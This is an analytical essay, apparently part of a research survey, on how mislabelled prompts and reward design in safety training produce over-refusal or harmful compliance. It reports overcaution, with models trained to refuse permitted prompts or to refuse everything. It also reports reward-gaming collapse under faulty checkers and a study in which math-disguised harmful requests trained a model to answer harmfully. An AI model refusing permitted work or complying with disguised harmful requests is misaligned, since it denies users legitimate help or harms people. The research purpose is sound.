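
| Reward model's lead for answering (h) | Break-even rate, permitted prompts | Break-even rate, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Never flips |
| 2/3 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 4/3 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | Never flips | 0% |

A stronger pull toward answering makes gate errors less harmful for permitted prompts but more harmful for prompts that should be refused. At h = 2, a harmful answer scores the same as a refusal even under the correct rubric, so any misrouting favors the harmful answer.

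Ideally for a developer, h is high on permitted prompts and low on harmful ones. OpenAI's helpful-only reward model may have come close to this. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, it scored refusals and disallowed answers about equally (h near zero), and on permitted prompts, a model trained on helpfulness should score a useful answer well above a refusal. By contrast, the first reward model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, so it would have offered permitted prompts little protection.

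Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten makes the reward model matter less. With h = 1, the break-even rate for permitted prompts falls from 87.5% to about 54%, and harmful prompts become immune to gate errors. Larger weights therefore guard better against harmful compliance but require a more accurate gate to avoid over-refusal. Fitted weights have no single break-even rate because they differ between response types and depend on the reward model.

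A wrong label can also affect training before reinforcement learning starts. Mu and colleagues presumably used the same automatic labels to choose the target behavior for their synthetic answers. If so, a permitted prompt labeled "hard refusal" gave the model a polished refusal to imitate, and the same four synthetic answers helped fit the weights. The opposite error is less likely to produce a harmful example, because OpenAI's filters checked ideal answers for disallowed content.

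### Three designs compared

The same analysis applies to later recipes, three of which are in the table. In the Beam row, a pass scores one point and a fail scores zero.

| Design | Permitted prompt with the label "harmful" | Harmful prompt with the label "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards, hand-set weights | Refusal 1, answer −1/3. Flips at 50%, or later with a helpful reward model | Refusal −1/3, harmful answer −1. Doesn't flip unless the reward model favors the harmful answer by more than 2/3 |
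| Pass/fail table like Beam's | Refusal 1, answer 0. Flips at 50% | Refusal 0, harmful answer 1. Flips at 50% |
| TARS | Refusal 1, safe answer 1. A tie, so it doesn't flip | The preference model decides. Flips only if it scores the harmful answer above the refusal |

The pass/fail rule in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) depends most on the label. If a harmful request is labeled "harmless", a harmful answer passes and a refusal fails. A more accurate judge would only reward the harmful answer more reliably, because the judge only determines whether the model answered, refused or pivoted. Reflection gives the judge extra context, such as the plain request behind a jailbreak, but under the published rule this context can't override the label.

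TARS is less sensitive to errors in either direction. Its safety score for harmful prompts penalizes harmful content but doesn't require a refusal, so when a permitted prompt is mislabeled as harmful, a refusal and a safe answer both get full marks. W is therefore zero, and the rewards on correctly labeled prompts of the same kind still favor answering.

However, a tie doesn't teach the model to answer, which is why TARS needed harmless prompts in the mix. The tie also holds only while the moderation score stays below 0.1. A good answer about the history of a massacre might have a moderation score of 0.2 and earn 0.8 points, while a refusal earns 1.

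The gate can also send a harmful prompt to TARS's general preference model by mistake. Kim and colleagues got a similar balance of safety and refusals when they used that model on all harmful prompts, so it must have scored safe responses above harmful ones fairly often. An occasional misrouted prompt should therefore do little damage.

### Confusing a soft refusal with a hard one

Rule-based rewards allow a third kind of error, since the gate can send a prompt to the wrong refusal rubric. Suppose someone asks for a method of suicide and the gate assigns the prompt to the hard-refusal rubric. A curt "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" then scores 1, while an empathetic reply that encourages the person to seek help probably scores 1/3 because of its excess content.

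Under the correct rubric, the scores are roughly reversed. Mu and colleagues rate a sample reply as "Less Good" because it doesn't encourage the user to seek professional help. That rating presumably corresponds to the class worth 1/3. G and W would then both be 2/3, so the preference between the two styles flips at an error rate of 50%.

Both rubrics score a reply that gives suicide methods at −1, at least 4/3 of a point below either refusal. Putting the prompt in the wrong category therefore affects the model's tone and support, but not whether it complies. That can still matter a great deal to a person in crisis. Putting malware requests in the soft-refusal category has milder consequences, because the model would learn to express sympathy to people who don't need it.

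A single accuracy figure for the gate should therefore not count all errors equally. Confusing the two refusal types is a different problem from confusing either with "comply".

### A group of eight answers

Suppose a model in GRPO training writes eight responses to a permitted question, answering it in six and refusing in two. The gate has wrongly put the question in the hard-refusal category, so each answer scores 0 and each refusal scores 1.

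The average score is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The advantages are

each answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58

each refusal: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73

Training makes all six good answers less likely and both refusals more likely. Under the correct rubric, the signs would be reversed, with +0.58 for each answer and −1.73 for each refusal. The wrong label changes only the direction of the update, so the developer couldn't detect the error from the update's size.

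The hand-set weights give the same result. With −1/3 for each answer and 1 for each refusal, the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73. In general, if a share q of the group refuses and there are only two different scores, the gap between the two advantages is

1 / √(q(1 − q))

The size of the difference in points cancels out. In the TARS example above, six answers with 0.8 points and two refusals with 1 point would produce the same advantages. A flaw that looks minor in the reward can therefore affect the model as much as a major one.

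This changes the break-even rate. For groups with the same split and only two scores, G and W have equal weight whatever their size, so the preference flips at an error rate of 50% if the wrong rubric favors the wrong behavior by any amount. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic graders, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With it, the formula G / (G + W) applies again.

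A misrouted prompt has no effect on the advantages if all eight responses get the same score. If the model refuses a permitted question only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups contain no refusal for the wrong rubric to reward. If it refuses 25% of the time, 90% of groups contain at least one. Wrong labels therefore mostly do damage on prompts where the model's behavior already varies, and these are often boundary prompts, which are also hard for the gate to classify.

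Removing tasks that the model already handles, as Reflection does, can increase the share of tasks with wrong labels. When a permitted prompt is labeled "harmful", a model that correctly answers it appears to fail, so the task stays. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 tasks have wrong labels, and the model behaves correctly on all 50 and on 760 of the other 950. The 760 are removed, but the 50 count as failures and stay, so the share of tasks with wrong labels rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240). Many of these mislabeled tasks would have no effect at first, because the model never gives the response that passes, but they would start to have an effect once refusals became more common.

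### Why average accuracy can mislead

The formula applies to each kind of prompt separately, but the 12% disagreement between OpenAI's automatic and human labels is an average over very different prompts. Although that average is well below a break-even rate of 50%, the rate for some kinds of prompt could be above it.

Suppose a training set has ten kinds of prompts with 100 examples each. The gate mislabels 4% of nine kinds and 84% of the tenth, which makes 36 + 84 = 120 errors, or 12% overall. If the tenth kind is news reports about crime and the gate labels most of them as harmful, the model will learn to refuse to summarize them, even though the gate's overall accuracy of 88% looks fine.

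Clusters like this are likely because a classifier that responds to depictions of violence will tend to repeat the same mistake across news reports, and an ambiguous clause in the policy can affect every prompt it applies to. In Ferrao and colleagues' relabeling study, students changed labels from safe to harmful much more often for disguised requests than for plain ones.

Graders' errors cluster in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, so no single error rate describes both groups.

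An unbalanced training set can also hide errors. Suppose a set with Beam's five-to-one mix has 5,000 prompts labeled "harmful" and 1,000 labeled "harmless", and 4% of each group have the wrong label. Then training rewards refusal on 200 permitted prompts and answering on the other 960, so the gate has misrouted 17% of permitted prompts. It has misrouted 40 of 4,840 harmful prompts, or 0.8%. A developer who checks only the labels' overall accuracy would find 96% and miss this difference.

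The right level of detail depends on what the model can tell apart. If a small model treats all questions about crime alike, correct labels on most of them can outweigh errors on news reports. A larger model may distinguish news reports from other questions about crime and learn the gate's mistake more faithfully. Greater capacity helped reduce over-refusal in Beam's early experiments, but it can't correct a label that is consistently wrong.

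### Why a fixed label doesn't average out

Random errors often matter less with more data. If a grader misjudges one answer in a group of eight, the other seven may still move training in the right direction, but a wrong category affects how all eight are graded.

Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If n answers have errors with correlation ρ, they carry roughly as much independent information as

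n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured ρ for automatic graders of math answers. In 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model, it was 0.53, which gives an effective sample size of 1.7. The correlation was close to zero for answers with text units and 0.59 for symbolic expressions. Some of it may simply reflect the difficulty of the question, as Xin points out.

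For a gate error, ρ is 1 because all the answers share the label, so the effective sample size is 1 whether the model writes eight answers or eighty. Going through the data again doesn't help if the label stays the same. Kim and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt in each of three passes, so all 24 answers to a misrouted prompt would have been graded with the wrong rubric. In OpenAI's 2024 experiments, the model saw each safety prompt only once, but its answers to a misrouted prompt would still have been graded with the wrong rubric.

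Labeling errors can average out only across different prompts of the same kind, and only if there are enough of those prompts. If the gate mislabels each prompt independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that most labels are wrong is 16% for a kind with five training prompts and about 2% for a kind with 25. Rare kinds can therefore cross the break-even point by bad luck, even when the gate is reasonably accurate.

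Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied a closely related kind of noise. They trained models to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With pass/fail scores, this changes each reward r to 1 − r and reverses the sign of every advantage. It is exactly what happens when a prompt lands in the wrong row of Beam's table. If the reversal has probability p, the average advantage is

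(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

where A is the correct advantage. Training keeps its direction while p is below 50%, and at p = 12% it retains 76% of its strength.

In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40% and above. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Reversing whole groups 10% of the time seemed to do less harm than reversing individual answers at the same rate (final scores of 0.883 and 0.863, compared with 0.884 without noise), though the second figure comes from only two runs. Reversing a whole group changes only the sign of the differences between answers, whereas reversing individual answers scrambles the ranking.

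These results don't carry over directly to a gate, because Plesner and colleagues decided anew on each pass whether to reverse a prompt's rewards, so a prompt with reversed rewards in one pass would usually have correct rewards in the next. They note that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots. With a fixed label, p for an individual prompt is either 0 or 1, and the formula describes only the average over many similar prompts.

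An experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, is closer in this respect because it reversed rewards by question. Reversing them for 40% of math questions lowered a Qwen model's score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The Qwen result may overstate how well models tolerate reversed rewards, since a related Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on the same test after training on random rewards.

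### What theories of noisy rewards add

Researchers studied faulty rewards before such rewards were used to train reasoning models. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe errors with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one. A developer who knows these probabilities can construct a substitute reward that is correct on average. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and notes that such errors can change which behavior is optimal. For a gate, the optimal behavior changes at the break-even rate.

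The same idea yields a correction for a gate. Let a be the share of permitted prompts that the gate labels "harmful", and b the share of harmful prompts that it labels "harmless". The grader scores each answer under both rubrics, which gives R_comply and R_refuse. The corrected rewards are

label "harmless": [(1 − b)R_comply − aR_refuse] / (1 − a − b)

label "harmful": [(1 − a)R_refuse − bR_comply] / (1 − a − b)

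These scores, averaged over the gate's errors, equal the score under the right rubric. With a and b both at 10% and the hand-set weights, an answer to a correctly labeled permitted prompt scores 1.17 and a refusal scores −0.5. The wrong label swaps the two scores. On average, answering therefore scores 0.9 × 1.67 − 0.1 × 1.67 = 1.33 points more than refusing, the same as with a perfect gate.

The correction restores the average by stretching the scores, but a misrouted prompt still rewards refusal. In this example, GRPO's normalization would also cancel the stretching. Gupta and Joshi explain that the published corrections for noisy rewards avoid this by acting after the normalization. More fundamentally, a and b have to hold for every kind of prompt. If the gate mislabels 4% of the prompts of most kinds but 84% of one kind, a correction based on the average leaves that kind on the wrong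 side of the break-even point. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable failure in mathematics, where a correction that used the true error rates didn't help against wrong reference answers that resembled the model's own mistakes.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze how GRPO behaves with noisy pass/fail rewards. Their central quantity is

J = (chance that a good answer passes) − (chance that a bad answer passes)

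The model improves if J is positive and drifts if J is zero. If J is negative, bad answers come to dominate. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the predicted change at J = 0. For permitted prompts under a table like Beam's, a good answer passes with probability 1 − e and a refusal with probability e. J is therefore 1 − 2e, which is zero when e is 50%, the same value the threshold formula gives.

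The theory predicts that as long as J is positive, noise merely slows learning. With a limited training budget, slower learning still means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models scored 16.0 or 14.6, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8 without noise. The analysis also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether an answer is good or bad. But a gate's errors depend on the prompt, so J can be high on average and still be negative for one kind of prompt.

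Errors that follow a pattern can be much more damaging than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and improved less than it should have. When the word was "python", it learned to write code-like text with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

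The researchers explain the difference by how common the wrongly rewarded behavior is at the start and by its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs with this behavior would have under correct grading. Common behaviors with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. A checker that wrongly accepted answers on only one side of the correct number did more damage than one that accepted errors on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes.

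Refusing a permitted request has a strongly negative conditional advantage (−1.73 in the group of eight above). By this account, a gate that consistently misroutes some kind of permitted prompt is most dangerous when the model already refuses such prompts fairly often. Correct labels on similar prompts would counteract the error, but this could not happen in the "python" experiment because the faulty rule applied to every problem.

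Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that a model can learn to trigger from errors tied to particular inputs. The first kind can cause collapse, while the second usually does gradual or limited damage. A gate error has features of both. The model can't change a prompt's label, so the damage should stay within prompts that the model treats as similar, but it can always give the wrongly rewarded response to those prompts. The evidence for the distinction comes mostly from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, so applying the distinction to safety training is an inference.

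Access to correct grading can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The equivalent for a gate is having experts relabel some of the prompts. In the example with ten kinds of prompts, they would need to correct 35 of the 84 errors in the tenth kind to bring its error rate below 50%. If they know which kind to check, they can expect to do this by checking about 42 of its 100 prompts. Checking 42 prompts at random from the whole set would correct only about five errors, three or four of them in the tenth kind.

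## How labelling errors and category balance show up in the trained model

Even a gate that sorts every prompt correctly can't guarantee a usable model. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every comply prompt in the evaluation. It had a perfect safety score because a model that refuses everything never gives harmful content. The problem came from the answers that annotators had collected, not from the categories of the prompts.

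### A model that refused everything

Refusing a comply prompt deserved a low rating, but annotators could give that rating only if a refusal was among the four answers they rated. Their instructions called for diverse answers without specifying how many comply prompts needed a refusal, and only a third had one. Since hard-refusal and comply prompts were equally common, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

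A reward model usually learns from such ratings by minimizing this loss over pairs of answers to the same prompt, where y_a has the higher rating:

−log σ(R(x, y_a) − R(x, y_b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For two thirds of the permitted prompts, no pair compared a refusal with a helpful answer. The reward model's scores for refusals on these prompts were therefore extrapolated from other prompts, and on most of those the refusal was the preferred answer.

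A toy version shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reward model can adjust only one number, b, a bonus for refusing that applies to every prompt. The loss is lowest when σ(b) equals the share of comparisons that refusals win. If they win three out of four, b is ln 3, so every refusal gets a bonus of about 1.1 points. A real reward model also takes the prompt into account, and this one did somewhat better, scoring needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. That near tie was still enough to favor blanket refusal, because a model that always refuses gets full marks on forbidden prompts and loses very little on the rest.

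Safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, and Mu and colleagues don't explain how such a small share could do so much damage. The probable reason is that the other 99% contained hardly any refusals, because it came from ordinary requests that a model seldom turns down. Nearly everything the reward model learned about refusals came from the safety data, so adding more ordinary data would not have diluted the imbalance.

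To repair the data, the researchers replaced one non-ideal answer to every comply prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. In the toy version, this makes wins and losses equal and brings b to zero, and the reward model can then lower its loss further only by using the prompt. The second model no longer refused everything, but still refused about 15% of permitted prompts in the human evaluation.

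This failure came from a lack of contrast within a category, so it would have happened even if every prompt had been labelled correctly. Rule-based rewards avoid it because the comply rubric penalizes any refusal the model writes during training, whether or not an annotator collected one like it.

Results for the medium-sized models show where the repaired human data still caused problems. In each cell, the first figure was measured after supervised fine-tuning and the second after reinforcement learning.

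| Training data | Answers without disallowed content | Permitted prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 71.1% → 84.9% | 97.3% → 95.6% |
| Human safety data (repaired) | 90.9% → 99.3% | 88.7% → 75.3% |
| Rule-based | 89.7% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.7% |

(The figures here and below again follow the paper's text where the published column headings seem to be swapped.)

After fine-tuning, the human-data and rule-based models answered permitted prompts at almost the same rate, but reinforcement learning then opened an 18-point gap. The different fine-tuning examples therefore explain little of the gap by themselves, and the rewards and category labels are the most likely causes.

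### What Mu and colleagues changed, and what happened

Mu and colleagues also varied one part of the rule-based method at a time, again with medium-sized models. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal to comply prompts shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, as Kim and colleagues later found with TARS. Showing the model more safety prompts overall made it safer and slightly more likely to refuse, and most improved the style of its refusals.

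Soft refusals were an exception to the trade-off. With the default mix, the models were poor at the empathetic style that the policy specified for prompts about self-harm. The mix had only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as comply prompts (the published counts give closer to a fifth). When the researchers raised the number to roughly match the comply prompts, the style improved and no other safety measure got worse. A small category can have too few examples, and adding more need not worsen other safety measures if its rubric doesn't conflict with the others about whether to answer.

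Grader size mattered most for permitted prompts. The next table gives the share of comparisons in which the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 5.18% | 23.23% | 32.67% |
| Small | 0.85% | 3.54% | 17.33% |
| Medium | 0.57% | 1.01% | 5.43% |
| Large | 0.28% | 0.51% | 1.52% |

The trained models reflected this pattern, with over-refusal falling as the grader grew and safety staying about constant. A grader that often ranks refusals above good answers to permitted prompts has much the same effect as a gate that misroutes those prompts, even if every label is right. Refusal style followed a U shape as grader size increased. Mu and colleagues suggest that the smallest graders mainly encouraged refusing, which the model learned to do well. Mid-sized graders reduced needless refusals but couldn't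 judge refusal style, and only the largest could do both.

Ranking errors are a better guide to a grader's quality than its accuracy on single propositions. On disallowed content, the extra-small grader was right 7.4% of the time and the small one 92.5%. These figures add up to 99.9%, which suggests that one grader nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always "no". With the extra-small grader, the reward still ranked about 95% of the hard-refusal comparisons correctly. This is possible because the reward uses the probability of "yes", which can vary usefully between answers without crossing one half.

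The researchers also removed whole components:

| Variant | Answers without disallowed content | Permitted prompts not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Synthetic examples in fine-tuning, but no rules in reinforcement learning | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Rules, but no synthetic examples | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Rules, but no reward model score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

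After fine-tuning on good examples, 56.2% of hard refusals had the ideal style, but reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness reward reduced this to zero. Leaving the examples out raised needless refusals from 6.3% to 11.2%. Dropping the reward model's score on safety prompts also raised them slightly, as one would expect if rewarding helpfulness helps prevent refusals of permitted prompts. However, the standard errors were above one point, so this increase could be chance.

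In another run, the human-data model had only 518 rated answers, as many as the rule-based method used. Its refusals almost never had the ideal style (1.2%, down from 93.8%), and it refused slightly more permitted prompts. In a separate run, where a reward model had learned from outdated safety data, adding the rules raised the share of permitted prompts the model answered from 80.1% to 90.8%. The rules can therefore make up for some faults in older labels, provided the gate itself uses the current policy.

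### How harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal

A trained model has no access to the gate's labels, so it has to sort new requests by the features that accompanied refusal in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines these features. In one example, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also connects refusal with the harmless parts of the prompt, such as the phrase "Can you help me", creating a video and endorsing a product. The paper calls these harmless features refusal triggers.

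To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o strip the harmful part from each harmful training prompt. They kept a result only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They then had GPT-4o reword each trigger at three levels, from a plain paraphrase to a version that dropped several details.

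The table shows how often an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused these harmless prompts before and after supervised fine-tuning on refusals.

| Harmless test prompts | Before training | After training on harmful prompts only | With benign prompts mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original triggers | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
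| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Without benign prompts, the model learned to refuse almost everything. With them, it refused less often the further a prompt was from the harmful original, though a 45% refusal rate is still high for a request about safely obtaining documents from an office. These test prompts are a worst case because they derive from the training prompts. Similarly, in a separate test on ordinary user questions, those that a trained Llama 2 model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal activations than those it answered, though this is a correlation.

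Xue and colleagues then paired the triggers with helpful answers and used them as benign training data. They compared 248 of these pairs with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. After fine-tuning with Alpaca, the uncensored Llama model refused 99.9% of a hard set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench and even 95.8% of grade-school math problems. With the 248 trigger pairs, it refused 59.2% and 1.0%. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward gave a similar gap on OR-Bench, with refusal rates of 98.5% for Alpaca and 57.1% for the trigger pairs.

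In the reinforcement learning runs, the model trained with the matched prompts failed to refuse 9.7% of harmful requests from one benchmark, compared with 0.3% when the benign data was Alpaca. The paper also overstates the gain in places. It says over-refusal was below the original level after fine-tuning, but its results show more refusals than before training on nearly every harmless test set. It also detects refusals by keywords, which can miss some refusals and count other answers as refusals.

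Still, 248 examples outperformed 22,000, so similarity to the forbidden prompts seems to matter more than quantity. When the researchers used reworded triggers as the benign data, refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%. *STAR-1* (2025) reports a milder version of the same trade-off. With up to 915 harmless look-alikes added to 1,000 harmful training prompts, two reasoning models answered 78.1% of safe questions, up from 68.9%, but their safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

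The answers can add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a common safety dataset open with a stock phrase before giving a reason, and it links such openings to reliance on superficial cues.

When a gate mislabels a permitted prompt as "hard refusal", the error is worse than it looks because the model can only learn to connect the prompt's harmless features with refusal. A correctly labeled harmful prompt also has harmless features, but it gives the model harmful ones to connect with refusal as well.

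### Why a label spreads to similar prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the spread mathematically. Training on a prompt x changes the model's weights, and those weights also determine its answer to any other prompt x′. For a small update, the change in the probability of the trained answer is roughly proportional to a similarity between the two prompts:

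change in P(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

Here z is the model's scores for possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and ∇z(x) describes how those scores change with each weight. K is large if the same weights matter for both prompts. The researchers looked only at the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

They estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 25 ordinary ones. By this measure, the first two groups remained very similar throughout fine-tuning. As the model learned to refuse harmful prompts, its probability of refusing the harmless look-alikes rose too, so this training did not by itself teach it to separate the two groups. The probability of refusal also reached about 10% for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form, although the model still answered it.

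The same reasoning applies to a wrong label. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news report about a robbery, and three permitted training prompts resemble this request. Two are labelled correctly and have a similarity of 0.3 each. The third is wrongly labelled "hard refusal" and has a similarity of 0.9. If the labels' effects differ only by similarity, the total push is 0.6 toward answering and 0.9 toward refusing. The model moves toward refusal although two thirds of the labels are right. The break-even error rate therefore applies to the share of wrong labels weighted by similarity, which is 60% in this example, and not to the unweighted share.

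Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity before safety training began. In an extra stage, they froze the model's later layers and trained the early and middle layers to represent 250 safe questions from XSTest differently from 500 harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned the model as usual on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. For comparison, they also did a run without the extra stage, adding the XSTest questions to the fine-tuning data instead.

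| Model | Training | OR-Bench: harmless prompts answered | PHTest: harmless prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Standard | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | XSTest questions added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Extra separation stage | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | XSTest questions added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Extra separation stage | 71% | 91% | 94% |
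| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | XSTest questions added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Extra separation stage | 85% | 90% | 91% |

The separation stage more than doubled the share of OR-Bench prompts that the larger Qwen model answered, with almost no loss of safety. The models also did well on XSTest, but its questions were in the training data. The stage also lowered answer quality somewhat in the two larger models. A language model judge preferred their answers to those of the standard versions about 46% of the time.

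Simply adding the XSTest questions helped much less, although Xue and colleagues' 248 prompts worked well. This is probably because the 248 were made from the harmful training prompts, while the XSTest questions were written independently of them. The separation stage also depends on labels. If someone had labelled news reports about crime as "harmful", this stage would have taught the model to represent them as harmful before it learned to refuse.

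### A lean toward refusing and the ability to tell requests apart

A change in refusals can mean two different things. The model may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

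d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means a stronger general lean toward refusing.

A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A model that refuses 97% of unsafe requests and 26% of safe ones has about the same d′, with a c of −0.62. The second model is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, but it looks safer on a test of harmful requests because it refuses more of both kinds.

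Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) with eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each priority came in a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a default for uncertain cases. The priority had a much larger effect on c than on d′. More explicit instructions lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these average values would refuse 80% of unsafe requests instead of 75%, and about 6% of safe requests instead of 5%.

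This experiment didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that training has the same limits. It also tested the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on no more than 30 requests each. But the two measures can be applied to trained models, including those in Xue and colleagues' study, which used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts from JailbreakBench and detected refusals of both in the same way. The last two columns are calculated from that study's figures, with the usual small correction for rates of 100%.

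| Uncensored Llama 3 | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning with Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Fine-tuning with matched prompts | 97% | 56% | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 2.1 | −1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with matched prompts | 95% | 18% | 2.5 | −0.3 |

Training improved the model's ability to tell requests apart (d′), whereas changing the system prompt did not. When Alpaca was the benign data, training also made the model extremely biased toward refusing. Matched prompts removed much of that bias. Their effect on d′ is clearer in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, where a difference of 0.4 on 100 pairs of requests could easily be chance.

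Signal detection theory also gives a reason why the balance of categories matters. If a model can't separate harmful and harmless prompts completely, the lean that earns the most reward is

c = ln(β) / d′, where β = (number of harmless prompts × G_harmless) / (number of harmful prompts × G_harmful)

and each G is the number of points by which the right behavior beats the wrong one. The next table assumes equal values of G and a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment.

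| Harmful to harmless prompts | Best c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.67 | 70% | 3% |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 to 1 | −0.67 | 97% | 30% |

The mix changes the lean but not d′, which fits the plain trade-off Mu and colleagues saw when they varied the ratio. The 5-to-1 row uses the mix that Reflection used for Beam. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes a more even mix, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and a tenth of the harmless ones taken from OR-Bench. Doubling G for one category has the same effect in the formula as doubling its number of prompts, so a developer can adjust either. Neither will help with requests that the model confuses, as Beam's published results show. Beam's lean is nearly the same for clear and gray-area requests (c is about −0.2 for both), but d′ drops from 2.8 for clear requests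 to 1.5 for gray-area ones.

Because d′ measures only refusals, a model with a low d′ may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally without acting on the distinction. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simple classifier can still detect the harmfulness of a request from a model's activations after further training has weakened its refusals. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven chat models, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points.

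### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

No published experiment seems to have deliberately mislabeled a known share of prompts in a gated safety recipe and measured the resulting model. The closest is in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewrote harmful requests as math problems and trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on both versions. A judge graded answers to the math versions for helpfulness, while the model was still penalized for complying with the plain versions. A gate would have the same effect if it labeled plain requests correctly but sent every request in mathematical disguise to the comply rubric, with no separate check for disallowed content.

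Within 60 training steps, the share of new math-style requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%. The behavior spread somewhat to harmful requests written as code. It barely spread to fictional scenes, requests beginning with "Hypothetically" or plain requests, so a test set of plain requests would have missed almost all of the increase in harmful answers.

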